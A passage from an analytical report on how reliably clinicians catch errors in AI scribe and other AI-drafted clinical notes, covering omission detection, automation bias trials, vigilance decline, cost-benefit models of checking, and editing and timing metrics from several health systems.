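Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, came closer to measuring a catch rate, because they audited the drafts. At a hospital in Seoul, they built a small language model that drafts emergency discharge notes from the patient's record. Six emergency physicians wrote notes by hand for 50 past cases, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

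The audit found one fabrication in the 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

Five of the six physicians (83%) caught the error, and the other signed off a procedure that never took place. With so few reviewers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. Even that understates the uncertainty, because all six reviewed the same error and more of them might have missed a different one. The error was also easier to catch than it would be in a clinic, because each physician had already written a note on the case that day and so had worked out what happened before seeing the software's version.

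Six of the drafts had omissions. Song and colleagues compared these drafts with the handwritten notes, in which the physicians had left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases. The researchers infer that most of the missing items were not critical to safety. The comparison doesn't show how often the physicians restored a missing item when they edited the draft, so there is no catch rate for omissions.

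Editing may even have made the notes slightly less correct. Three other emergency physicians scored the notes for correctness on a five-point scale, without knowing which version they were reading. The untouched drafts averaged 4.45, the edited notes 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. The gap between drafts and edited notes is tiny, the raters agreed poorly on correctness, and the gap was no longer significant when the researchers used only the raters' first look at each case. Still, the formula for the residual error rate assumes that reviewers add no serious errors, and that assumption gets riskier as drafts improve. When 49 of 50 drafts contain no fabrication, a hurried editor has few fabrications to remove but can still add errors to any draft.

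### Do clinicians miss omissions more often?

O'Kane and colleagues repeat the usual argument that omissions are harder to find than false statements. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) makes a stronger version of this argument about tools that search a patient's long medical history. A doctor who has not read the history cannot tell what the tool left out, and reading all of it would defeat the purpose of the tool. That argument is weaker for a scribe's note, because the doctor was at the visit. The article acknowledges that its authors know of no large study of the harm from such omissions, partly because omissions are hard to measure.

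*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many omissions clinicians find. Three clinicians reviewed AI summaries of visit transcripts and hospital stays, and highlighted important material in the source that the summary had left out. In the 38 reviews they did without software help, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average. They took 11.4 minutes per review, far longer than most clinicians could spend between patients. They also had the source text and explicit instructions to look for omissions, which a clinician in a busy clinic doesn't have, but they lacked that clinician's memory of the visit.

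A language model drew up the list of omissions behind the 50.4%, using a human-written summary as a guide to what was important. Clinicians would have drawn up a slightly different list. When two of them labelled a sample, their agreement with the model on omissions was 0.66 for visit notes and 0.80 for hospital stays, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Their agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.72 and 0.85. If the lists are about the same length, a score of 0.66 means that about two thirds of the items on each list are also on the other. Even a very careful clinician might therefore find only two thirds to four fifths of the omissions on the model's list, which makes 50.4% less alarming than it would be if 100% were achievable.

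Bedi and colleagues don't give a matching catch rate for false statements. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing material with planted errors caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. Fox and colleagues suggest that a tendency to miss omissions is characteristic of software checkers and not of review in general. One experiment is not enough to settle this, and similar rates don't show whether physicians caught most of the errors or only a few.

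The overall catch rate depends heavily on whether reviewers catch omissions as well as hallucinations. O'Kane and colleagues report that typically 1.47% of note sentences contain a hallucination, and 3.45% of transcript sentences matter but are left out of the note. About 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions were serious enough to change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. At these rates, a hypothetical visit with 50 sentences of conversation and a 25-sentence note would average about 0.16 serious hallucinations and 0.29 serious omissions. A reviewer who caught every hallucination but no omissions would therefore catch only 36% of serious errors.

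### Disagreement about what counts as an error

A catch rate also needs an agreed list of errors, and clinicians often disagree about what belongs on it. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two board-certified clinicians judged 250 possible omissions that software had found in 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one of them considered 141 to be clinically meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. A doctor who restored only those 71 would have a catch rate of 100% if omissions count only when both clinicians consider them meaningful, but 50% if one clinician is enough.

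Clinicians also leave a lot out of their own notes. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. Some of these omissions are probably mistakes, but a good note is selective, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their test is stricter than the standard for an adequate clinical note. If a doctor sees that a draft leaves out a detail and decides it doesn't matter, they have reviewed the draft properly, but in an audit that decision would look the same as a failure to notice.

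The problem also occurs with hallucinated findings. *RadMatch* (2026) put errors into radiology reports, each intended to be clinically significant. Four radiologists then looked for the errors without knowing how many there were or where they were. They judged 71% of the hallucinated findings insignificant, often because the added finding was benign.

The radiologists' results also give a rough idea of how many errors specialists can find when that is their only task. On reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged an average of 4.2. If everything they logged was a planted error, they found between 60% and 84%. False alarms were rare, with three errors logged in 32 readings of clean reports. The two annotators who built the answer key for the dictation study had similar limits, each missing about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one of them found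 were minor, but a hospital that expects busy clinicians to catch every error is expecting more than trained annotators achieved.

### Flawed advice about a diagnosis

The clearest experimental evidence that wrong AI output misleads doctors comes from diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants in both groups looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

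Blinded assessors gave the physicians' reasoning an average score of 84.9% when all the advice was correct and 73.3% when some of it was flawed. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is an average that includes three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

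Not all of that loss is automation bias. Correct advice may have raised the control group's scores above what the doctors could have managed alone, and a physician who spotted a flawed recommendation and ignored it would still have lacked that help. Because the trial had no group without AI, it doesn't show how much worse doctors do with bad advice than with none.

Diagnosis also differs from proofreading in what the doctor already knows. The physicians in the trial didn't know the answer, so it was sensible to give some weight to a capable model's recommendation, even though it sometimes misled them. A doctor checking the allergy line in a draft only needs to remember what the patient said.

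That should make errors in a scribe's note easier to reject once the doctor looks at them, but the doctor may be less likely to look. The trial participants had more than twelve minutes per case and were there to think about it, whereas a clinician reviewing a note may think the hard part of the visit is over. Half of the cases in the flawed group also contained bad advice. Serious errors in scribe notes are much rarer, so clinicians have less reason to be suspicious. The trial is good evidence that fluent, wrong text can influence trained doctors, but its 14 points can't be converted into a catch rate for notes.

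A later trial suggests that doctors can resist bad advice better when they are shown where to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three cases. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The physicians evidently had the knowledge to do better but did not always apply it without a prompt.

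### Senior and junior reviewers

Whether experienced clinicians catch more errors matters because teaching hospitals often have trainees write the notes. The Seoul study suggests that they may, but its only evidence is one inexperienced physician missing one error. The New York study included only residents, so they can't be compared with senior clinicians. Everyone in the first diagnosis trial was trained, so it shows that doctors can still follow bad advice after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped.

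Experienced doctors may catch more errors than trainees, or fewer. An experienced doctor knows what a note on chest pain should contain and may notice a gap that a trainee would miss, but may also be busier and have less patience for proofreading. *From authoring to editing* raises a longer-term concern about trainees, who have traditionally learned clinical reasoning partly by writing notes. If they start out by editing AI drafts, they may never acquire the judgement that review depends on. No study described here tests that, and a hospital would be unwise to assume that notes signed by senior doctors are safer.

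### What is known from ordinary clinics

The evidence from clinicians who use AI scribes daily is mostly self-reported. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, the survey of UK general practitioners, 141 respondents were current users. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% reported correcting nearly all of their documentation, while 16% reported correcting a tenth or less. Roughly half described the errors as insignificant or minor.

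These answers show that many GPs do read and change their drafts. They can't show how many errors the GPs miss, because nobody can report an error they did not notice. In the notation used earlier, where *e* is the share of drafts with an error and *d* is the catch rate, the share of drafts in which a clinician finds an error is

errors found = *e* × *d*

A GP who finds errors in 10% of drafts could be catching 80% of the drafts with errors if the scribe errs in 12.5% of drafts, or only 20% if it errs in 50%. The 16% who correct very little could have excellent software or be skimming. A correction may also have nothing to do with accuracy, since clinicians often edit for style or billing.

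A health system that wants a catch rate for planning therefore has to use one measured on a different task, and its estimate will depend on which task it chooses. Suppose that 500 of its 10,000 drafts contain a serious error. If its clinicians do as well as the physicians who signed dictated notes, they will correct about 244 of those errors and leave 256. If they do as well as the Seoul physicians did with the splint, they will leave only about 83. Neither study tested clinicians reviewing a scribe's account of their own visits, or followed its reviewers over time to see whether their checking changed.

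## Whether checking fades with months of use

A catch rate from the first weeks after launch is useful later only if clinicians keep checking in the same way. They might check less well if they tire while working through a batch of drafts, come to trust the scribe after a long run of good ones, or decide that careful checking is no longer worth the time. Laboratory experiments show tiredness and misplaced trust developing within minutes or hours. There is much less evidence about changes over months. In a study of 1,295 scribe users in Sweden, clinicians edited about as much later on as they had in their first two months.

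### Tiredness during a long session

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more signals from German submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, describes his simulated display, the Clock Test. A pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and the subject had to report the occasional double step. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments by other researchers, at least half of the decline came in the first 15 minutes, and it was usually complete after 20 to 35.

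A doctor who saves twenty drafts for the evening and spends two minutes on each will read for 40 minutes, which is long enough for this kind of decline to occur. But notes vary more than a moving pointer does, and studies of complex tasks have conflicting results. In some experiments, subjects who watched 6 to 36 sources of signals showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed signals throughout.

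Tiredness alone can't explain a decline from one month to the next. Mackworth's subjects recovered after a half-hour break, and a doctor who was tired on Monday evening can start fresh on Tuesday. Tiredness could lower the catch rate over a year only if clinicians started saving up more drafts or reviewing them later in the day, which a clinic can check in its records.

In many vigilance experiments, subjects remained able to tell a signal from the background but became more reluctant to report one, and their false alarms fell too. This change has little to do with tiredness. The chapter suggests that subjects may have learned how rare the signals were. A doctor could change in the same way. In her first week, she might check the transcript when she has a faint doubt about a dose, but by the sixth month she might let such doubts go because they have nearly always proved unfounded.

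Early experience seems to have a lasting effect. Subjects who started with frequent signals did better in later tests than those who started with rare ones, whether the later signals were frequent or rare. If the same applies to AI scribes, a clinician who began with an error-prone version may stay more watchful than a colleague who started using it after it improved.

### Trust after a run of good drafts

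In the founding experiment on complacency, 40 people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored for malfunctions (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*). They also had to catch any malfunction the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were substantially worse at catching missed malfunctions than people in the switching group.

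The constant group included people whose system was consistently poor, so consistency seems to matter as well as accuracy. Clinicians might grow complacent with an AI scribe that makes the same number of errors every week, even if that number is fairly high.

The effect disappeared when people had nothing to do but monitor, and they caught failures very efficiently however reliable the system was. A doctor who reviews a draft while answering messages and thinking about the next patient is more like the people who were also flying the plane. This result is some of the better evidence for giving clinicians protected time to review. But the experiment had only four half-hour sessions, so it can't show what happens after thousands of notes.

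Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how doctors respond to wrong advice after a run of correct advice. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast imaging findings that guides what the doctor does next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

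| Experience of the radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested the wrong category, the very experienced radiologists made fewer errors than their colleagues, but they still gave the wrong category more than half the time. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA.

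All 27 radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much those suggestions contributed to their following wrong ones later. A radiologist who saw a wrong suggestion on the first mammogram might have followed it too. The average reading time per mammogram fell during the experiment, which could be due to growing trust or just practice with the software. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, that no patient depended on the answers, and that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40.

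People can also assume that nothing is wrong when an AI system flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its cases included an unusually high number of AI errors, but a missing prompt on a scan resembles an omission in a draft note.

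Interviews suggest that everyday users notice they have started checking AI's work less, though often only afterwards. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted its work without checking properly. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started verifying things again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Several had checked less on purpose because a task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. One said that when busy they might not notice they were checking less, so asking clinicians whether they still check carefully is unlikely to establish whether they do.

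The same researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. Two of the agent's six solutions were correct, two had a flaw that made a visible test fail, and two passed the tests but had a hidden flaw. The participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden flaws (39%), and they were usually confident even when they had missed one. They fixed 12 of 24 when the hidden flaw came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came between the two.

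An obvious mistake may therefore sharpen attention only briefly. A scribe that turns a stomach drug into "plant care" might make a doctor read the next note more closely, but perhaps not the one after that. The evidence is weak, because the 1 in 11 comes from only six people and some hidden flaws were much harder to find than others. Overall, participants caught about 40% of hidden flaws, whether or not they had already seen a visible failure. They caught 28% in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them their first results, including what they had missed.

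### When checking less is a reasonable choice

Some clinicians may check less because they have weighed the costs. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a draft contains a serious error, *d* is the catch rate of a careful check, *L* is the loss avoided by catching one error, and *c* is the cost of the check. Measuring *L* and *c* in minutes, careful checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 60% of serious errors, each of which would otherwise take 100 minutes to sort out. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 minutes per draft, more than the two it takes. If only 0.5% do, it saves 0.3 minutes and isn't worth doing. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 3.3%.

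At the lower error rate, a doctor who signs 4,000 notes a year would spend 133 hours checking them all and catch 12 serious errors, which would otherwise have taken 20 hours to sort out, so skimming looks sensible to the doctor. But if the 250 doctors in a health system all skim and catch nothing, 5,000 of their million notes a year will contain a serious error. Careful checks would have corrected 3,000 of those errors.

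The time needed for checking grows in proportion to the total, so a large total does not by itself make the doctors' choice wrong. The conflict arises because the doctor and the health system may put different values on *L*. A busy doctor might count only the extra work an error will cause them. If the full loss, including harm to the patient, is equivalent to 1,000 minutes, the same check saves 3 minutes even at an error rate of 0.5%, so it is worth doing on every draft.

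Treating all drafts alike also leaves out the options between a full check and none. A doctor could read only the allergies and medicines carefully. If that took ten seconds and caught 40% of serious errors, it would save 0.2 minutes and take 0.17, so it would be worthwhile even where a full check was not. A note that starts a new drug probably deserves more time than one that records a routine follow-up.

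The larger weakness is that doctors have to estimate *p* from the errors they find. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and a doctor catches 80% of those, they find one in 4% of drafts. If their catch rate then slips to 20%, they find one in only 1%, so the scribe seems to make a quarter as many serious errors, which looks like a good reason to check even less. Doctors who deliberately decide how much to check based on this estimate could leave as many errors in the notes as those who trust the scribe without thinking about it.

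Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out a version of the cost argument in which the reviewer chooses how long to check. It assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters. If there is one, the chance of still not having found it falls exponentially as checking continues, and the average time to find it is *t*. Taking *L* as the loss avoided after subtracting the time needed for the repair, checking pays only when the error rate is above *t*/*L*. A reviewer who knows the true error rate and wants to minimise total minutes should then check for

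best checking time = *t* × ln(*p* × *L*/*t*)

and the share of finished work that still contains an error will be

residual error rate = *t*/*L*

The second formula does not include the drafts' error rate, so as long as checking is still worthwhile, a more accurate AI makes the work faster but leaves just as many errors after checking. With Lijo's illustrative values (*t* = 5 minutes, *L* = 590 minutes), the residual error rate is about 0.85%. If the drafts' error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the best checking time drops from about 12 minutes to 4, and the catch rate drops from 92% to 58%.

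The doctors at the clinic described earlier, where the scribe improved but the residual error rate stayed at 1%, might therefore not be careless. A manager who sees the catch rate fall should find out whether the drafts have improved before blaming anyone. However, the formulas depend on the assumption about how people find errors, and a doctor between patients is unlikely to calculate the best checking time.

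Underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it by the same factor. In Lijo's example, the error rate is high enough that everyone still does some checking. A reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value spends about 12 fewer minutes checking each draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall after dealing with the extra missed errors. A reviewer who believes it is ten times its true value loses only about 7 minutes. Doctors who don't know how good a scribe is are therefore safer assuming it is worse than it seems.

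Lijo tested how understating the error rate affected an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked 40 short financial briefs containing nine figures each. Twelve of the briefs contained a planted error. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. When the instructions gave the true error rate, 30%, the reviewer caught all 12 errors. When they put the rate at 3%, it checked nothing in 29 briefs and missed 9 of the 12 errors. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so every miss was a figure it had not looked up. When told to treat the 3% figure as unverified, it still missed 7.

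The test used one program that followed penalties set in its instructions, so it doesn't directly show how people behave. But it rules out tiredness as an explanation and shows that a wrong belief about the error rate can be enough to stop checking. The program also tended to check everything or nothing, although a single lookup would have caught about a third of the errors. That kind of partial check might suit a busy clinician.

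### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

Public records make it possible to track how individual software developers review AI drafts over time. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied 400 developers' repeated reviews of code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects between January and July 2025, 11,429 reviews in total. On average, each developer approved 30.5% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half. Among the 173 developers with at least 20 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the latest tenth.

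Approval of human-written changes showed no trend over the same months, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. Their comments on AI-written code did not become shorter or less specific either, which suggests that they had not stopped paying attention. About half of the 400 developers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

The study has no data on defects in the approved code, so it can't show whether the extra approvals were mistakes. The agents may have improved, or developers may have learned which tasks to give them. Approvals still rose with a reviewer's experience after Yu and colleagues accounted for the calendar date, which is some evidence against a general improvement in the agents. This doesn't rule out developers getting better at using the agents.

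Clinicians also face a different choice from developers, who can reject a proposed change and leave the software as it was. A doctor has to produce a note for every visit. The closest equivalent to approving a change is signing a draft unchanged, which a doctor may do because the draft is right. Code reviewers can also run tests, whereas a doctor relies mostly on memory of the visit. The study makes it more plausible that doctors' checking of AI-drafted notes changes gradually over months, but the six-point rise can't be used to estimate how many clinical errors they miss.

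### Scribe users over longer periods

The closest evidence from AI scribes comes from Capio, a healthcare provider in Sweden. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) collected 18 months of editing records from 1,295 clinicians, two thirds of them general practitioners. They compared each clinician's first two months of use with their later use during the study.

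| | First two months | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Median editing time, edited notes | 84.0 seconds | 84.5 seconds |
| Notes with no recorded edits | 42.4% | 41.2% |

If clinicians had gradually stopped correcting drafts, the share of unedited notes should have risen and editing time should probably have fallen. Neither happened, which is evidence against a large drop in editing after the first two months.

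The study by Sanmark and colleagues is weaker evidence about checking. The software timed the interval between a clinician's first and last edit, so it would record almost no time for a doctor who read for two minutes and then corrected one digit. The records also don't show whether an edit corrected a dose or only changed the style. For unedited drafts, the researchers couldn't tell whether clinicians accepted them, discarded them or changed them later in the medical record.

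The two-month baseline may also be too long. Complacency appeared in the flight simulator after 20 minutes, so a clinician could already have been skimming by the third week, and the comparison would then show no change. The comparison also groups a clinician's third month with their fifteenth. Clinicians who gave up on the scribe stopped contributing notes, so the later figures cover only those who were happy to keep using it.

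Capio also had unusual safeguards. The software imposed a review period before anyone could transfer a note to the medical record, and managers could monitor how often clinicians edited. These measures may have kept editing steady, so it may not stay steady in clinics without them. Some of the researchers worked for the scribe's vendor, but the person who ran the statistics did not.

Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians* describes records from July 2023 to March 2025 at Providence, a US health system. Clinicians spent less time on notes in their first month of using the AI scribe. Their after-hours documentation time did not fall immediately, but it declined steadily afterwards. Robyn Husa, one of the researchers, suspects that clinicians first used their evenings to review the AI's notes and spent less and less time doing so as the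 tool became part of their routine.

Husa presents the decline in evening hours as a benefit, and it may well be one. Clinicians could have become quicker at finding the lines that need attention, or moved the review into the working day. But less careful reading would also reduce evening hours, and the study did not measure how many errors remained in the notes.

Clinicians' skills could also decline over months, which would lower the catch rate even if they tried just as hard. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so differences between the patients or the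 seasons might explain some of the fall. For clinicians who use AI scribes, the skill at risk would be remembering and organising what happened in a visit without a draft.

Neither the Swedish nor the Providence study measured the catch rate, so neither shows whether clinicians miss more errors after a year. To find out, researchers would need to measure the same clinicians' catch rate at several points, perhaps in the first, sixth and twelfth months. They would also have to record each software update, or they could mistake a change in the drafts for a change in the clinicians. To separate the causes of any decline, they would need to know where each draft came in a session and how long it had been since the clinician last found an error.

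Such a study would need roughly 100 serious errors in each period to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% with the usual statistical power. Researchers would have to examine about 2,000 drafts per period if 5% contain a serious error, or about 20,000 if only 0.5% do.

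## What editing and timing records reveal

Few health systems could examine 2,000 drafts by hand several times a year, but many already hold a cheaper kind of evidence. If the software keeps the draft as well as the signed note, and logs when someone opens and signs it, a health system can calculate four figures without anyone listening to a recording:

- **Edit share:** the proportion of the draft's words or characters that the clinician changed before signing.
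- **Unedited share:** the proportion of notes that clinicians signed without changing anything.
- **Open time:** how long the note was on the screen before the clinician signed it.
- **Signing delay:** the time between the end of the visit and the signature.

Editing and timing records are easy to collect and can cover every note. But they are hard to interpret, because clinicians edit for many reasons besides fixing errors, and a note may be open without anyone reading it.

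### Three ways to measure an edit

The simplest method counts words. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, the scribe's vendor counted each added, deleted or substituted word as one edit. The edit share was then

word-level edit share = word edits / words in the signed note

Edits as a share of the final note's length can exceed 100%. A clinician who cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words has made 200 edits to a 100-word note, a share of 200%.

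Other researchers count character edits using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives the normalised Levenshtein distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1.

A third measure tries to capture meaning. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and equals 1 when their numbers are in the same proportions. The change in meaning is then

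change in meaning = 1 − cosine similarity

Suppose a draft has 240 words, or about 1,440 characters with spaces. It says that the patient takes 50 mg of prednisone, a steroid, when the doctor said 5 mg. Here is how correcting the dose compares with two edits that make no difference to the patient's care:

| Change to the draft | Word-level edit share | Normalised Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|
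| Correct "50 mg" to "5 mg" | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| Shorten "patient" to "pt" twelve times | 5% | 4.2% |
| Delete 40 words of small talk | 20% | 16.7% |

By word count, deleting the small talk scores almost 50 times as high as correcting a tenfold overdose. *MindCopilot* (2026), a paper on people writing with language models, similarly criticizes Levenshtein distance for giving every substitution the same weight, whether the change is trivial or corrects a fact.

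The measured change in meaning would probably be tiny too, because the measure mostly reflects what a text is about, and both versions describe the same patient, disease and drug. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, the New York residents' edits to the AI drafts averaged 31.5% by normalised Levenshtein distance but only 2.4% by change in meaning.

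### The UC Davis pilot

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes the Davis pilot in full. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered to try a scribe used it for 7,545 notes. Some used it for 10 notes, and one used it for 809.

The team asked each physician to rate about 20 of their own drafts on an online form, which took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. Most rated fewer than 20 despite reminders, so the 356 ratings covered 4.7% of the notes. The form asked about omissions, unsupported statements, bias and "accidental inclusions", meaning things from the visit that the draft reported wrongly or attributed to the wrong person. Physicians scored each problem from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

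| Problem | Drafts with the problem | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Unsupported statement | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Some drafts had more than one problem. Of the 356, 19 (5.3%) contained a potentially serious error, meaning one that scored 4 or 5. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another wrongly said the patient should continue their current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

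The true rate of serious errors in these drafts may be higher than 5.3%, because physicians could report only the errors they noticed. But they were looking for errors, usually on the day of the visit, so they may have found more than they would in an ordinary review.

Technical problems limited the vendor's note-by-note editing data to 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

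Taylor and colleagues propose tracking both unedited and heavily edited notes to detect changes in vigilance early. But they had not yet linked editing to the error ratings, so the pilot does not show that physicians who edit less also miss more errors.

Their published figures suggest the link may be weak. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as the family doctors. The editing figure comes from only 21 notes, and the pilot included only three of these specialists. Still, doctors seem able to rewrite a third of a draft without finding anything unsafe in it.

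The totals for the whole pilot support the same conclusion. Physicians reported no problems in 68% of the drafts they rated, but edited 85% of the notes for which the vendor had data. If the two samples are similar, physicians must have edited at least 53% of all notes without reporting any of the four problems.

An unedited share of 14.9% is therefore hard to interpret. With 68% of drafts apparently free of problems, reviewers who caught every problem could still have left that many unedited. The figure is also consistent with physicians signing one note in seven without reading it. A vendor can present a low edit share as evidence of good drafts, while a safety officer may take it as evidence of skimming. Taylor and colleagues use editing both as a secondary indicator of note quality and as a sign of vigilance.

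### What clinicians change, and why

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, 2026) examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians. The researchers divided the edits into 713 units, each covering one or more neighbouring sentences, and labelled everything that changed in each unit. About 40% of the units involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses. Only 12% involved terminology, and 7% tone or certainty.

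Most of the edits thus concerned clinical content, but they weren't necessarily corrections. Some probably were, as when a clinician changed "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, to "500 mg". Others made the draft more specific without contradicting it, for example by changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" or "cramping" to "cramping at night". The researchers had no recordings and did not check whether the draft or the edit was right.

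When Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians about their reasons for editing, fewer mentioned accuracy than mentioned style or billing:

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Making the note professional and quick to read | 26 of 30 |
| Meeting billing, legal and evidence standards | 25 of 30 |
| Adding detail that the specialty needs | 25 of 30 |
| Protecting the accuracy of the record | 17 of 30 |

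The table counts people, so it can't show how many edits each reason accounts for. The reasons also overlap. One clinician described writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have lupus, but the cautious wording may also be more accurate.

Edits like that are common at Irvine. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 draft sections with their final versions. In the passages they reworded, clinicians introduced cautious terms such as "likely" or "possible" in 4,803 sections and removed them from 3,135. The most frequent swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

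In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted medical terms in 71,173 sections of AI-drafted notes before and after clinicians edited them. Everyday terms fell by 28% and professional terms by 29%. Direct translations, such as changing "high blood pressure" to "hypertension", accounted for only about 1.2% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted. The researchers conclude that most editing restructures the text.

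*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts, signed notes and transcripts for 248 patients in a Melbourne emergency department. The median draft had 168 words. Doctors added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero. Of the 872 additions, 722 (83%) contained information already in the transcript, so the doctors were mostly restoring details the scribe had left out.

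A high edit share could therefore mean that clinicians are trimming notes in Irvine but restoring omissions in Melbourne, so one hospital's figure is a poor standard for another. In its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) similarly advises organisations to set thresholds for scribe measures in general from their own baseline and to revisit them as the mix of patients changes.

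Doctors sometimes add information that the scribe never had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed the assessment and plan sections from 30,000 US visits that used a commercial scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the software's inputs did not support. A doctor might add a test result that nobody had mentioned aloud. Such an addition is better evidence that the doctor was thinking about the patient than a deleted pleasantry would be, though it does not show that the scribe made a mistake.

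Jeong and colleagues describe edit distances as "coarse proxies" for clinically meaningful edits. They sort clinical edits into five kinds: correcting a factual error, restoring an omission, condensing, changing how specific a statement is, and changing how certain it is. A health system could count only the first two, which would leave out most of the style and billing edits. But it would need a language model or a person to sort the edits, and a falling count could still mean either less careful reading or better drafts.

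### Charting unedited notes from month to month

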